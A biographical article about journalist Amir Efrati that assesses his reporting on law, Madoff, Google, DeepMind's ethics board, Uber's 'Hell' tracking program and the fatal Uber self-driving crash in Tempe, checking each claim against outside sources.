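# Amir Efrati: from Wall Street Journal reporter to executive editor of The Information

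## Legal reporting at The Wall Street Journal

Amir Efrati is an American journalist who covers technology companies and, in recent years, artificial intelligence companies in particular. He is co-executive editor of The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business that he helped launch in 2013. Before that, he spent nine years at The Wall Street Journal, where he mainly covered the law for roughly the first six.

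- **2004:** joins the Journal after graduating from the University of Iowa, in his home state.
- **2004 to about 2010:** reports on the Justice Department, the federal courts and white-collar crime, with some work on health.
- **About 2010 to 2013:** covers Google, Yahoo and other internet companies.
- **2013:** leaves for The Information, where he later becomes an executive editor.

Nearly all of this account comes from Efrati's profile page at The Information and the note in which its founder, Jessica Lessin, announced his hiring in 2013. The trade site Talking Biz News quoted the note at length. Lessin, a former Journal reporter, joined the paper in 2005, worked on stories with Efrati there and describes him as a friend, so she was in a good position to know his work but not to judge it neutrally. The dates and the degree are unlikely to be wrong, but the claims about scoops and influence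 need to be checked individually.

### The 2007 article on law graduates

Efrati's beat at the Journal included prosecutors, judges and financial fraud. The only article from those years that Lessin described in any detail, however, was about lawyers' job prospects. "Hard Case: Job Market Wanes for U.S. Lawyers" ran on the front page on Monday 24 September 2007. It argued that graduates of elite law schools had never done better, with big firms paying new lawyers up to $160,000, while most other graduates faced flat pay, scarce openings and large debts that their schools had done little to warn them about.

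The full text survives in a reprint, The EDU Ledger's *Stingier job market awaits new law school grads*, which credits the Associated Press and acknowledges a contribution from Mark Whitehouse but omits the byline. Lessin attributes the article to Efrati, as did a pseudonymous reader who commented on the day of publication under *Wall Street Journal Cover Story* (2007), a post on a blog for contract lawyers. The reader proposed a mock Pulitzer for Efrati and pasted in a similar comment from the Journal's own site, stamped 3:58 that afternoon. This is an informal source, but it dates from the day itself and is independent of Efrati's later employer.

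Efrati based his case on supply and demand. Commerce Department data showed that the legal sector more than tripled in real terms between 1970 and 1987, but grew by only 1.2% a year from 1988, less than half the pace of the wider economy. American law schools awarded 43,883 law degrees in 2005-06, up about 16% from 37,909 in 2001-02. At 1.2% a year, the legal sector would have grown by about 5% over those four years, though the comparison is rough because some new lawyers replace those who retire. The number of accredited schools had also risen by 11% since 1995, partly because law schools make money, as classes can be large and costs are low.

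For the article, Efrati interviewed people who owed more than $100,000. Scott Bullock, a 2005 graduate of Seton Hall, owed $118,000 and earned $50,000 a year as a personal-injury lawyer. Mike Altmann had borrowed $130,000 to attend Brooklyn Law School and was reviewing documents for big firms at $20 to $30 an hour. Both debts were above the averages the article gave for 2006 graduates, who had borrowed $54,509 at public schools and $83,181 at private ones.

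The evidence on pay was mixed. Inflation-adjusted starting salaries rose 4% in public-interest jobs and 8.6% in government between 1994 and 2006, while median family income rose at least 11%. A survey of about 650 Chicago lawyers found that the top quarter of earners gained 22% in real terms between 1975 and 1995 while the average income of everyone else fell, but that period ended 12 years before the class of 2007 graduated. The most directly relevant statistic was evidence against the thesis. The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which pools schools' surveys of their graduates, put the median starting salary in private practice at $95,000 for the class of 2006, up 40% from 1994 after inflation. The thesis could be right only if those surveys were flawed.

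Tulane University was the best example. It had told U.S. News & World Report, whose rankings applicants consult, that its 2005 graduates entering the job market had a median salary of $135,000. Only 24% of that year's graduates had answered the survey, and a Tulane official conceded that they were probably the most successful.

A hypothetical class of 100 shows how far off such a figure can be. In this class, 20 people earn $135,000 and 80 earn $55,000. The high earners are happy to report their pay, and 16 of them reply, but only 8 of the others do. That makes 24 replies, the same response rate as Tulane's.

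| | Whole class (100) | Those who replied (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Earning $135,000 | 20 | 16 |
| Earning $55,000 | 80 | 8 |
| Median salary | $55,000 | $135,000 |
| Mean salary | $71,000 | about $108,000 |

Every reply in this example is truthful, but the published median is still nearly two and a half times the real one. The error comes from who chooses to answer, not from the low response rate alone. If 24% of each group had replied, the survey would have included about 5 high earners and 19 low ones and given the correct median of $55,000. Carlos Davila-Caballero, Tulane's assistant dean for career development, described this pattern to the Journal, saying that people tend to keep their salary private "unless it's a high amount".

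Even with full replies, an average salary could have been misleading. On the day the article appeared, Adam Smith, Esq., a site on the business of law firms, posted a chart of 22,665 graduate salaries with two separate peaks. About 22% of salaries were between $40,000 and $50,000, and another 17% were between $135,000 and $145,000. The average of those two groups falls between them, at a salary few graduates earn. NALP's *Market for New Law Graduates at Highest Level in 20 Years* reported a similar pattern the next year for the class of 2007, with 16% of salaries at $160,000 and 38% at $55,000 or less.

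Job categories could mislead too. Brooklyn Law School advertised that 41% of its latest graduates worked at firms of more than 100 lawyers. Joan King, the director of its career center, conceded that this included temporary lawyers, many of them paid hourly without benefits. She called their number "minimal" but would not provide it.

There was a reasonable case against the article's thesis. Two months earlier, NALP (2007) had called the market for new graduates "quite strong", with 90.7% of the class of 2006 employed, the highest rate since 2000. The reprinted article should have included that figure. Its argument still holds, though, because the employment rate includes jobs regardless of pay, and the struggling graduates in the article all had some work, even if it was temporary or badly paid. The thesis gained support later. By 2011, after the recession had cost thousands of young lawyers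 their jobs, ABA Journal's *Law Job Stagnation May Have Started Before the Recession* treated the downturn as part of a longer structural change.

The legal press picked the story up quickly. ABA Journal's *Law School Secret* summarized it for practicing lawyers and led with the complaint that schools had failed to warn their students. The summary also gave $96,356 as the average starting pay of Tulane's graduates, when Efrati had reported it as the average for those in private practice, and the error made the graduates' pay look better. Adam Smith, Esq. argued that the real story was that there were two job markets drawing on different pools of candidates, and agreed that schools should disclose more. Some contract lawyers called for lawsuits and letters to state attorneys general, while others had no sympathy for anyone who had borrowed that much without doing research first.

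Lessin went much further, writing that the article "forced some law schools to change their shady marketing practices" and helped persuade some college graduates not to study law. She named no school. The only reform that can be dated came before the article. Efrati himself reported that the University of Richmond had begun, in the previous couple of years, to publish how many of its graduates were contract lawyers (7 of the 57 in private practice from the class of 2006). Law professors were already arguing in public for better data, and the dean of New York Law School had warned in 2005 that many students could not earn enough to manage their debts. Efrati's front-page story may well have pushed some schools to change, but the only evidence that it forced any of them to is Lessin's sentence, which she wrote six years later when she was hiring him.

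### The Madoff fraud

According to his profile at The Information, Efrati was the first to report the arrest of Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market. FBI agents arrested Madoff on 11 December 2008. He ran a New York brokerage and also managed money for private clients. The money management business was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with the money of later ones.

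Outside reports give decent support for half of that. Reuters' *Bernard Madoff arrested by FBI*, published that Thursday, cited the Journal for both the arrest and the fraud charge. A news agency does not usually credit a competitor for something it has already confirmed itself, so the Journal was very probably ahead of Reuters. It cannot have been ahead for long, because the Justice Department announced the arrest the same day, and Esposito's ABC News story, *Feds Charge* (2008), is time-stamped 8:52 that evening. At about the same hour, Newser's *Top Broker Collared for Running $50B Ponzi Scheme* (2008) was summarizing a Journal report that already included the $50 billion figure and the parallel civil case from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

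On Friday 12 December the Journal also reported that Madoff's sons had turned him in. AFP credited the paper with this detail, and Truthdig's *Top Broker Busted for $50B ‘Ponzi Scheme’* quoted the story at some length. All these outlets credited the newspaper without naming its reporters. The Journal's speed is therefore well documented, but the claim that Efrati personally had the first report rests on the profile.

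Lessin also wrote that Efrati "led" the paper's Madoff coverage. In CJR's *Journal on Top with Madoff/SEC Scandal* (2008), Ryan Chittum, a press critic who had worked at the Journal, judged a week after the arrest that the paper was beating its rivals. But the front-page story that prompted his praise was Zuckerman and Scannell's *Madoff Misled SEC in '06, Got Off* (2008), which drew on documents showing that SEC investigators caught Madoff misleading them in 2006 and let him register as an investment adviser. Tom Lauricella was the Journal reporter who explained the arrest on PBS NewsHour, in *Prominent Trader Charged with Multi-Billion Dollar Fraud*. At least four reporters shared the story in print, though "led" might refer to coordination inside the newsroom, which bylines do not record.

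Efrati's own part is easiest to see in *Probers Work Backward on Madoff* (Scannell and Efrati, 2009), published on 23 January 2009. The article explained why the case was awkward for investigators, who usually start with a tip, strike deals with junior employees and work up to the suspected mastermind. Madoff had confessed first and said he acted alone, and his firm's records of what it did with clients' money were in disarray or did not exist. The SEC therefore had to work down through the people around him. It had sent a subpoena on 16 January to a longtime employee, JoAnn Crupi, and was preparing another for her senior colleague Frank DiPascali.

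Most of this came from unnamed sources, cited as "a person familiar with the matter". Crupi's lawyer confirmed on the record that she had received a subpoena. The SEC declined to comment, and the reporters noted that neither employee had been charged. No one confirmed on the record that DiPascali had been subpoenaed or that the authorities disbelieved Madoff's claim to have acted alone. The SEC later included the article and the Zuckerman and Scannell story in its numbered Madoff exhibits.

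### Sentencing and the judges

According to The Information's profile of Efrati, federal judges later cited his reporting from these years on "egregious criminal sentencing." Lessin's note includes a shorter version of the claim, but it also comes from The Information, so it does not corroborate the profile. Neither source identifies a judge, a case or an article.

The Journal published stories in this period that fit the description. One, which survives in the ABA Journal's summary, *Public Outrage Boosts Sentencing in Child Porn Cases*, was about federal judges who objected to the punishments that Congress and the sentencing guidelines prescribed for possessing or sharing child sexual abuse images. The average federal term had risen from about three years in 1994 to roughly seven in fiscal 2006, and an Arizona state court had sentenced a former teacher with no criminal record to 200 years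 for possession. A later Journal article, quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, covered how judges sentenced these crimes after Supreme Court rulings in 2005 and 2007 made the guidelines advisory. In the year to September 2009, they went below the recommended range in 44% of cases, up from 27.2% two years before.

Judges considering a lenient sentence would have found numbers like these useful. But neither the summary nor the quotation names the reporter, and without a named opinion, the claim that federal judges cited Efrati's work rests on The Information's account of its own editor.

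## Covering Google and helping to launch The Information

Around 2010 Efrati moved from covering the courts to covering internet companies, chiefly Google and Yahoo. Unlike an arrest, a phone in development leaves no public record until the company unveils it. Many of his Google stories therefore relied on unnamed sources, and readers mostly had to wait to find out whether the stories were right.

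The 2013 hiring note that Talking Biz News quoted mentions five of Efrati's stories about Google: its social network, its plans for wireless networks abroad, its strained relations with Samsung, Motorola's "X" phone and Apple's break from Google's maps. Some were newer than others. In July 2010 the Journal reported that Google was talking to the game makers Playdom, Playfish and Zynga about a service to compete with Facebook, citing "people familiar with the matter", according to AFP's summary, *Google 'building social network rival to Facebook'* (2010). A writer at eWeek asked whether this was the worst-kept secret in the industry, since the blog TechCrunch had reported earlier that month that Google had put $100 million into Zynga. Google launched its social network, Google+, the following year.

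The wireless story of May 2013 also said that Google planned to build and run networks in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia with local partners, and hoped to connect a billion or more people, according to AFP's *Google eyes emerging markets networks* (2013). ABC News' *Google to Build Wireless Networks in Africa, Asia* (2013) noted that balloons or blimps might broadcast the signal over hundreds of square miles. Three weeks later Google announced Project Loon, a network of balloons.

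### The X phone and Apple's maps

On 21 December 2012, Efrati reported that Google was developing a handset codenamed the "X phone" with Motorola, the phone maker it had bought that May for $12.5 billion. Reuters' *Google working on "X Phone", "X" tablet to take on rivals* (2012) attributed the report to people familiar with the matter and said Google aimed to win market share from Apple and Samsung. The Next Web's *Surprising no one, Google and Motorola reportedly working on building device* (2012) relayed that the phone was due in 2013 and would "stand apart" from the Nexus phones Google already made with other manufacturers, though Motorola had run into obstacles.

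John Gruber, who writes a widely read blog about Apple, called the report "vapor" in Daring Fireball's *WSJ* (2012). He argued that it amounted to someone at Motorola telling Efrati that the company was trying to make a great phone, which every phone maker tries to do.

Elmer-DeWitt (2013) noted in *Google's Moto X* that reviewers had the phone, the Moto X, by early August 2013, and that it cost $200 with a contract. Efrati had correctly reported the maker, the year and the letter in the name. Gruber still had a point, because readers in December 2012 learned almost nothing about what the phone would do. The Journal had also mentioned an X tablet, but Motorola never released one under Google's ownership.

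The Samsung story, two months after the first X phone report, helps explain why Google wanted a strong phone of its own. Samsung sold about 40% of the devices that ran Android, Google's mobile software, and Google executives feared that it would use that share to renegotiate their arrangement and cut into Google's mobile advertising, according to the opening that survives in Linux Today's *Samsung Sparks Anxiety at Google*. Andy Rubin, then head of Android, reportedly told senior colleagues at a 2012 meeting that Samsung could become a threat. The passage, which Birmingham (2013) quoted in *Why Google is afraid of Samsung*, attributes the remark to one unnamed person. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Google is wary of Samsung's growing power* cited the same article in reporting that Google might be using Motorola to protect itself.

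It did not work out that way, and Google soon gave up Motorola. Efrati later wrote an analysis for The Information arguing that the "temporary subsidiary" had helped Google a lot, despite its reputation as a failed experiment. His first example was the cheaper Moto G, which cost under $200 without a contract and was pushing down smartphone prices. His evidence that the phone was selling well in Brazil and India came from Motorola executives, who had an interest in believing it.

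Efrati's story about Apple's break with Google Maps is easier to check because the outcome was known within days. In early June 2012, he and Lessin, who then signed her work Jessica Vascellaro, reported that Apple would replace Google's maps on the iPhone and iPad with its own. The passages in MacDailyNews' *Apple to dump Google Maps off iPhone and iPad* (2012) cite one person familiar with the plans, who said Apple could preview the software at its developer conference the following week, and current and former Apple employees, who said the company had been working toward the switch for years.

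Apple announced the change at that conference (SiliconANGLE, *Is Apple's Map App Better than Google's?*, 2012). By November, Samet, Fruin and Nutanong were examining how the new maps had changed the experience of using apps that depended on them (*Duking it out at the Smartphone Mobile App Mapping API Corral*, 2012).

The Apple site 9to5Mac had already reported in May that Apple was preparing its own maps, with a 3-D mode, according to WGBH's *Apple to Google Maps we have our own app for that* (2012). Efrati and Lessin added the history and the financial stakes, citing an Opus Research estimate that ads tied to maps or locations made up about 25% of the roughly $2.5 billion spent on mobile advertising in 2012, or about $625 million. Lessin told NPR that the smartphone market itself was the bigger prize. Her hiring note calls the article an "investigation", which seems accurate.

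### The dispute over Google search

Efrati's article "Google Gives Search a Refresh", which Lessin left off her list, drew a public rebuttal. It ran on page B1 on 15 March 2012. Efrati reported that Google was beginning a long overhaul of its search engine based on semantic search, a method of working out what the words in a query refer to.

Amit Singhal, Google's head of search, later illustrated the problem in Xconomy's *Google Gets A Second Brain, Changing Everything About Search* (2012). Someone who types "Taj Mahal" may want the mausoleum, the blues musician or a restaurant down the street. Google could not determine from word statistics which of these mattered more. A database of "entities" (people, places and things) at least lets the engine treat the three as separate, each with its own facts. Google had acquired such a database when it bought the start-up Metaweb in 2010, and had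 expanded it from 12 million entities to more than 200 million.

Efrati got some of this on the record from Singhal and some from unnamed people familiar with the project. A Google spokesman declined to discuss future features, according to an extract on a University of Maryland, Baltimore County web page. The changes would start within months and could directly affect 10% to 20% of all searches, a figure Search Engine Roundtable quoted.

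Danny Sullivan, who had covered search engines since 1996, answered in Search Engine Land's *WSJ Says Big Google Search Changes Coming?* that Google already did most of this. It had searched for synonyms of people's words since 2003. It had also offered direct answers, with a calculator and parcel tracking by 2004, stock charts by 2005 and weather by 2006. In 2010 it had promoted Google Squared, a tool that pulled facts from web pages. Sullivan suspected a publicity effort that had gone further than Google intended. The company faced criticism over the quality of its results, and Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was sending some iPhone users' questions to other services. He expected the "10 blue links" to remain the core of the results page.

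Other specialists agreed with him. The writer at Search Engine Roundtable challenged readers to find anything new in the story, and ArnoldIT's *Google and Semantic Search* (2012) called it "faux excitement". Singhal then posted his own reply, saying Google's understanding of the world was still "pretty darn limited" and its first moves were "baby steps".

Two months later Google launched the Knowledge Graph, built on that database. Singhal now said it felt like "a sea change" (MPR News, *Google strives to enlighten with new search tool*, 2012). His two descriptions are weak evidence of how big the change was, since he gave the modest one while critics were complaining of hype and the grand one while launching a product.

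Efrati was right about the timing and the technology. Sullivan was right that direct answers were not new, and his history would have improved the article. But his examples mostly show that Google could already return facts for certain kinds of query, not that it could tell the mausoleum from the musician, which was the purpose of the enlarged database. The launch neither confirmed nor refuted the estimate in Efrati's report of 10% to 20% of searches.

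### Leaving for The Information

In July 2013 Lessin announced that Efrati was leaving the Journal to join her new, still unnamed publication. She praised him as "a scoop maven and a smart, analytical thinker". She seems to have wanted similar qualities in all her reporters. In an interview in American Journalism Review's *‘The Information’ Website Launches; Access is Subscription-Only* (2013), she said she wanted reporters whose relationships got them to news early and who could then step back and explain it.

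Lessin founded The Information, though people sometimes describe Efrati as a co-founder. He was her second hire, after Eric Newcomer, and joined as a senior reporter in mid-August, according to TheWrap's *Ex-WSJ Tech Reporter Jessica Lessin Poaches Ace Google Beat Writer for Startup*. Lessin had already published at least one scoop on her own, and TheWrap corrected an earlier version of its article that gave Efrati a part in it. His profile at The Information says only that he "helped launch" the site. The confusion about who founded it is understandable because Lessin's letter on the site's about page begins "We founded", but the page names her alone as founder, and she writes that she owns the publication and has no venture capital behind it. TheWrap also noted that she was married to a senior Facebook executive when she hired Efrati, which is relevant to the site's early stories about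 Facebook and its rivals.

The site opened on 4 December 2013 with a staff of about eight, including Lessin. A subscription cost $39 a month or $399 a year. At the annual price, a thousand subscribers bring in $399,000, so a small newsroom can support itself with a readership too small to earn much from advertising. But it has to offer those readers something they can't get free elsewhere. "If we just write the same stuff that everyone else writes, we can't compete," Lessin told American Journalism Review.

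One weakness of selling exclusives is that any other outlet can repeat the news within minutes. Lessin responded to this concern by citing "Free Agents", Efrati's feature about prominent executives between jobs. Blogs had picked up what it revealed about Scott Forstall, a former Apple executive, which she considered free publicity. She said subscribers valued the full list of 12 people they might try to recruit. Her argument is weaker for a single fact, such as the price of an acquisition, which loses most of its value to a subscriber once everyone has it.

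Efrati in effect brought his Google beat and sources with him to The Information, and he wrote a good share of its early exclusives. Between 4 and 19 December he wrote five stories labelled "Exclusive", one of them with Lessin, and all five involved Google. They covered a television box, Android in China, a trial of smart thermostats, the head of YouTube and, on 11 December, artificial intelligence.

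### Deep learning and DeepMind

AI was part of that beat from the first day. One of The Information's launch stories, by Efrati and Lessin, was about Rubin, who had moved from Android to a robotics project at Google. Rubin had confirmed the project the night before, so the story only added details, including its code name, "Replicant".

In "Facebook, Google in 'Deep Learning' Arms Race", published on 11 December, Efrati reported that Facebook, Google and Microsoft were competing to hire the handful of experts in deep learning. Deep learning means training many-layered artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. Efrati described it as a once-obscure field that was already improving speech recognition and the targeting of online ads. According to a companion piece at The Information, deep learning was one reason Siri understood its users better than it had two years before.

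Just over six weeks later, on 26 January 2014, Efrati reported a much larger example of the same shortage. He wrote that Google had beaten Facebook to a deal to buy DeepMind, a London AI company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded in 2010 and that was known mainly for the quality of its researchers. He cited two unnamed sources and put the price at more than $500 million, while the technology site Re/code reported $400 million. Later accounts are closer to Efrati's figure. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* gave more than $600 million, and Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843, gave $600 million.

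More surprisingly, Efrati wrote that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. DeepMind had pushed for it, he wrote, and the board would draw up rules for how Google could and could not use the technology. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, welcomed the decision. One machine-learning researcher told Re/code that it smacked of "self-aggrandizement". Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, wondered what DeepMind was so worried about.

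Confirmation came slowly. Later in 2014, MIT Technology Review published a profile of Hassabis that, according to 9to5Google, described him as setting up the board. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported that Suleyman told Wired UK in October 2017 that the board was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of intellectual work. The second group was a public research unit that Legassick and Harding (2017) had just announced in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, and it was separate from the board Google had promised in 2014.

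The Guardian had meanwhile been asking who sat on the original board. DeepMind "consistently refused to say" and would not confirm that the board had ever formally met, according to a Guardian passage quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit*. The board's starting date is also uncertain. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017), drawing on The Guardian, put the first meeting in early 2016. But Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes a safety board meeting at SpaceX that Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman attended before they backed the rival lab OpenAI, which started in December 2015. In the passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed.

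Hodson's article suggests that Efrati had understated the arrangement. A person familiar with the deal said that before the acquisition, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. A second source told Hodson that all three founders were on the board. If both sources were right, the board had legal power over technology that nobody had built yet. It may have had little to do in the meantime, which would fit with how little outsiders saw of it.

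The board's fate is only partly known. In 2021 the Journal reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had called off talks about giving DeepMind more independence, and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review the lab's work, according to Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021). This may have been the 2014 board with new members or a different body. Either way, it is hard to see a panel of Google executives limiting what Google could do, as DeepMind had wanted in 2014. Hodson had thought that the staff's loyalty to Hassabis also protected the lab's independence. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

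## Reporting on Uber and self-driving cars

Efrati's reporting on Google led fairly directly to covering Uber. Google's venture arm invested in the ride-hailing company in 2013, and David Drummond, Google's top lawyer, joined Uber's board. Google was also developing a self-driving car, a project that later became Waymo, a separate company under Alphabet. Uber set up its own self-driving unit in 2015. A company with working self-driving software could sell rides without paying drivers, so Uber and one of its investors were now pursuing the same business.

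That made Drummond's board seat awkward. He announced his departure around the start of September 2016, and Efrati reported that he had not attended board meetings for some time. Lessin wrote in her column at The Information that courts are strict about giving all directors equal access to information, and that it was unclear how the two companies had handled his absences.

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken trade secrets when he left Google. Uber settled on 9 February 2018, according to Fortune. Efrati was still following the case in 2020, when he covered Levandowski's guilty plea for The Information.

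### "Hell" and the Seoul complaint

On 12 April 2017 Efrati reported that Uber had secretly tracked the drivers of Lyft, its main American competitor, from 2014 to early 2016. BGR's *The secret software Uber once used* (2017) credits him by name. The tracking program was called "Hell", a play on "Heaven", an internal tool that showed Uber its own drivers and passengers. Only top executives and a few data scientists and other staff knew about Hell, according to Engadget's *Uber's 'Hell' program tracked and targeted Lyft drivers* (2017).

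Uber created fake Lyft rider accounts and gave them false locations. Each account could see up to eight nearby drivers, so Uber could map Lyft's fleet by placing fake riders in a grid across a city. Uber also used the data to find people who drove for both companies. It sent them more rides than it sent drivers who worked only for Uber, and offered them bonuses for completing a certain number each week, according to Wccftech's *Uber Reportedly Used a Secret “Hell” Program*.

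The evidence was hard for outsiders to judge. Star-Advertiser's *Uber used secret program to track Lyft drivers* attributed the story to an anonymous source who was not authorized to speak publicly. According to ITPro's *Ex-Lyft driver claims Uber's Hell project violated privacy laws*, Uber at first disputed that it had favored some drivers, then stopped commenting.

Within two weeks of Efrati's story, a former Lyft driver filed a class action under the Federal Wiretap Act, according to Zorthian's *Former Lyft Driver Sues Uber Over ‘Hell’ Tracking Program* (2017). The plaintiff estimated that 60% of Lyft's roughly 315,000 drivers in 2016 had also worked for Uber, leaving about 126,000 Lyft-only drivers who might join the case. Because the suit followed Efrati's story, it does little to corroborate his reporting. Better support came on 8 September, when the Journal reported from its own unnamed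 sources that the FBI was investigating the program, according to Fortune's *Uber Is Facing an FBI Investigation Over Software Tracking Lyft Drivers* (2017).

The Seoul story, from March 2017, had stronger evidence. It was about a 2014 visit that Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, made to an escort-karaoke bar with his girlfriend at the time, Gabi Holzwarth, and five Uber employees. Women at the bar wore numbers, and some male employees picked women to accompany them, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber executives' visit to a South Korean escort-karaoke bar in 2014*. Kalanick and Holzwarth reportedly left after about 45 minutes. A female marketing manager who was there complained to Uber's human resources department a year later.

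Holzwarth spoke on the record, and The Information saw messages in which the manager said the evening had made her feel "horrible as a girl", according to Gizmodo Australia. Holzwarth also said that Emil Michael, a senior Uber executive who had been in the group, called her about three weeks before the story appeared. In the Forbes summary that Gruber (2017) quoted, she alleged that Michael asked her not to talk to the press and to describe the visit as ordinary karaoke. Michael said he called to warn her that reporters might get in touch. The passages these outlets quoted name The Information but no reporter, so the byline is less firmly documented than for "Hell".

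Michael left Uber that June, and Kalanick resigned as chief executive later that month. Uber was also dealing with a former engineer's account of sexual harassment, the Waymo lawsuit and a revolt by its investors, so there is little basis for crediting either departure to this story.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a safety driver behind the wheel. On 7 May, Efrati published an article headlined "Uber Finds Deadly Accident Likely Caused By Software Set to Ignore Objects On Road".

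Efrati's two unnamed sources said that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg but that the software "decided it didn't need to react right away", according to the long extracts in Phoenix New Times' *Uber Autonomous Car Detected Pedestrian Before Fatal Impact but Didn’t Stop*. Uber's executives believed that engineers had gone too far in tuning the system to react less to harmless objects. The "perception" software, which combines the sensor data and labels what is around the car, had probably worked. Uber told The Information that it could not comment during a federal investigation. It gave Phoenix New Times much the same answer, without disputing any of the details.

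This kind of tuning involves a trade-off. A car's sensors pick up many things it should not brake for, such as a plastic bag in the wind. Braking for one of them is a false positive, and failing to brake for a real hazard is a false negative. Suppose the software scores each object from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be a hazard, and that bags usually score between 10 and 50 and pedestrians between 40 and 100. A car that brakes for scores of 40 or more will stop for almost every pedestrian and for some bags. Raising the threshold to 60 makes the ride smoother, but the car will then ignore any pedestrian who scores between 40 and 60. To reduce both kinds of error, engineers have to make the software better at telling bags from people.

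Efrati said Uber would have accepted more risk of missing something because it wanted a comfortable ride and was "racing" to offer rides without safety drivers in the Phoenix area by the end of the year. The New York Times had reported a similar goal in March, based on company documents. Ars Technica's *Software bug led to death in Uber’s self-driving crash* (2018) said that the software had classified Herzberg as a false positive, which went further than the passages it quoted.

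Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, found the account puzzling. In *Uber reported to have made an error tuning perception system* (2018), he argued that a person walking a bicycle is an ordinary sight and that several sensors should have picked her up clearly. He thought it more likely that the system had detected but misclassified her. He also used an example to show how much safety depends on the safety driver's attention. If a car misses something every 100 miles and its driver catches 999 of every 1,000 misses, one gets through every 100,000 miles. With an inattentive driver, that distance falls toward 100 miles.

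One of Templeton's readers suspected that the leak was meant to suggest Uber could fix the problem by turning up the sensitivity. There is no evidence that this was the sources' motive, but people inside Uber did have an interest in making the fault sound easy to correct.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, soon confirmed part of Efrati's report. Its preliminary findings, covered on 24 May in Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), agreed that the system had detected Herzberg. The full account came in November 2019, in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators used the car's own data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted her:

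| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
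| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier positions, so it treated one woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary or moving with traffic. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its safety drivers were trained for jaywalkers.

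The system recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, a feature called "action suppression", because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The car began to slow gradually and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Suppression probably made the crash worse, but by then the software could not have prevented it. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 meters per second squared and let it build by no more than 5 meters per second squared each second. Reaching full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time remaining. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. The more serious failure came in the previous four seconds, when the software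 did not recognize that the pedestrian was crossing.

Efrati's sources were therefore right that the car had detected Herzberg and that Uber had held back the car's reactions to avoid false alarms. They were wrong about perception, because the software never identified her as a pedestrian. Templeton's guess about misclassification was closer. Until the last moments, the system treated her as a real object that was not in the car's path, and the data does not show it dismissing her as something harmless like a plastic bag.

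The biggest difference is in the cause. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by a television show she was streaming on her phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. Efrati also covered the driver's distraction, in a briefing headlined *Uber Car’s ‘Safety Driver’ Was Watching Hulu Ahead of Deadly Crash*.

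The NTSB listed Uber's weak safety culture, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's light oversight as contributing factors. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, partly because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one in autumn 2017, and it seldom reviewed the video that would have shown them using their phones.

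Efrati's May report, whose headline began "Uber Finds", may have described what Uber's executives believed at the time with complete accuracy, but it was a less reliable account of the crash. Uber later did much more than tune the software. Engineers made it keep an object's history when the object's classification changed, programmed it to account for jaywalkers, and removed action suppression. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

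### The warning inside Uber, and the limits of other companies' cars

In December 2018 Efrati reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before Herzberg's death. Miller warned that the cars were routinely having accidents that were the fault of their operators or the technology, and that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. Uber responded that its team was focused on returning to the road safely. The company resumed limited testing later that month.

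Other journalists had already reported problems in the program, including Morris (2018) in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*. Miller's email mattered because it showed that executives had received a specific warning from one of their own managers. The NTSB later found evidence that fits his complaint about operators. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, fired nine and retrained the others. Uber also had no dedicated safety manager.

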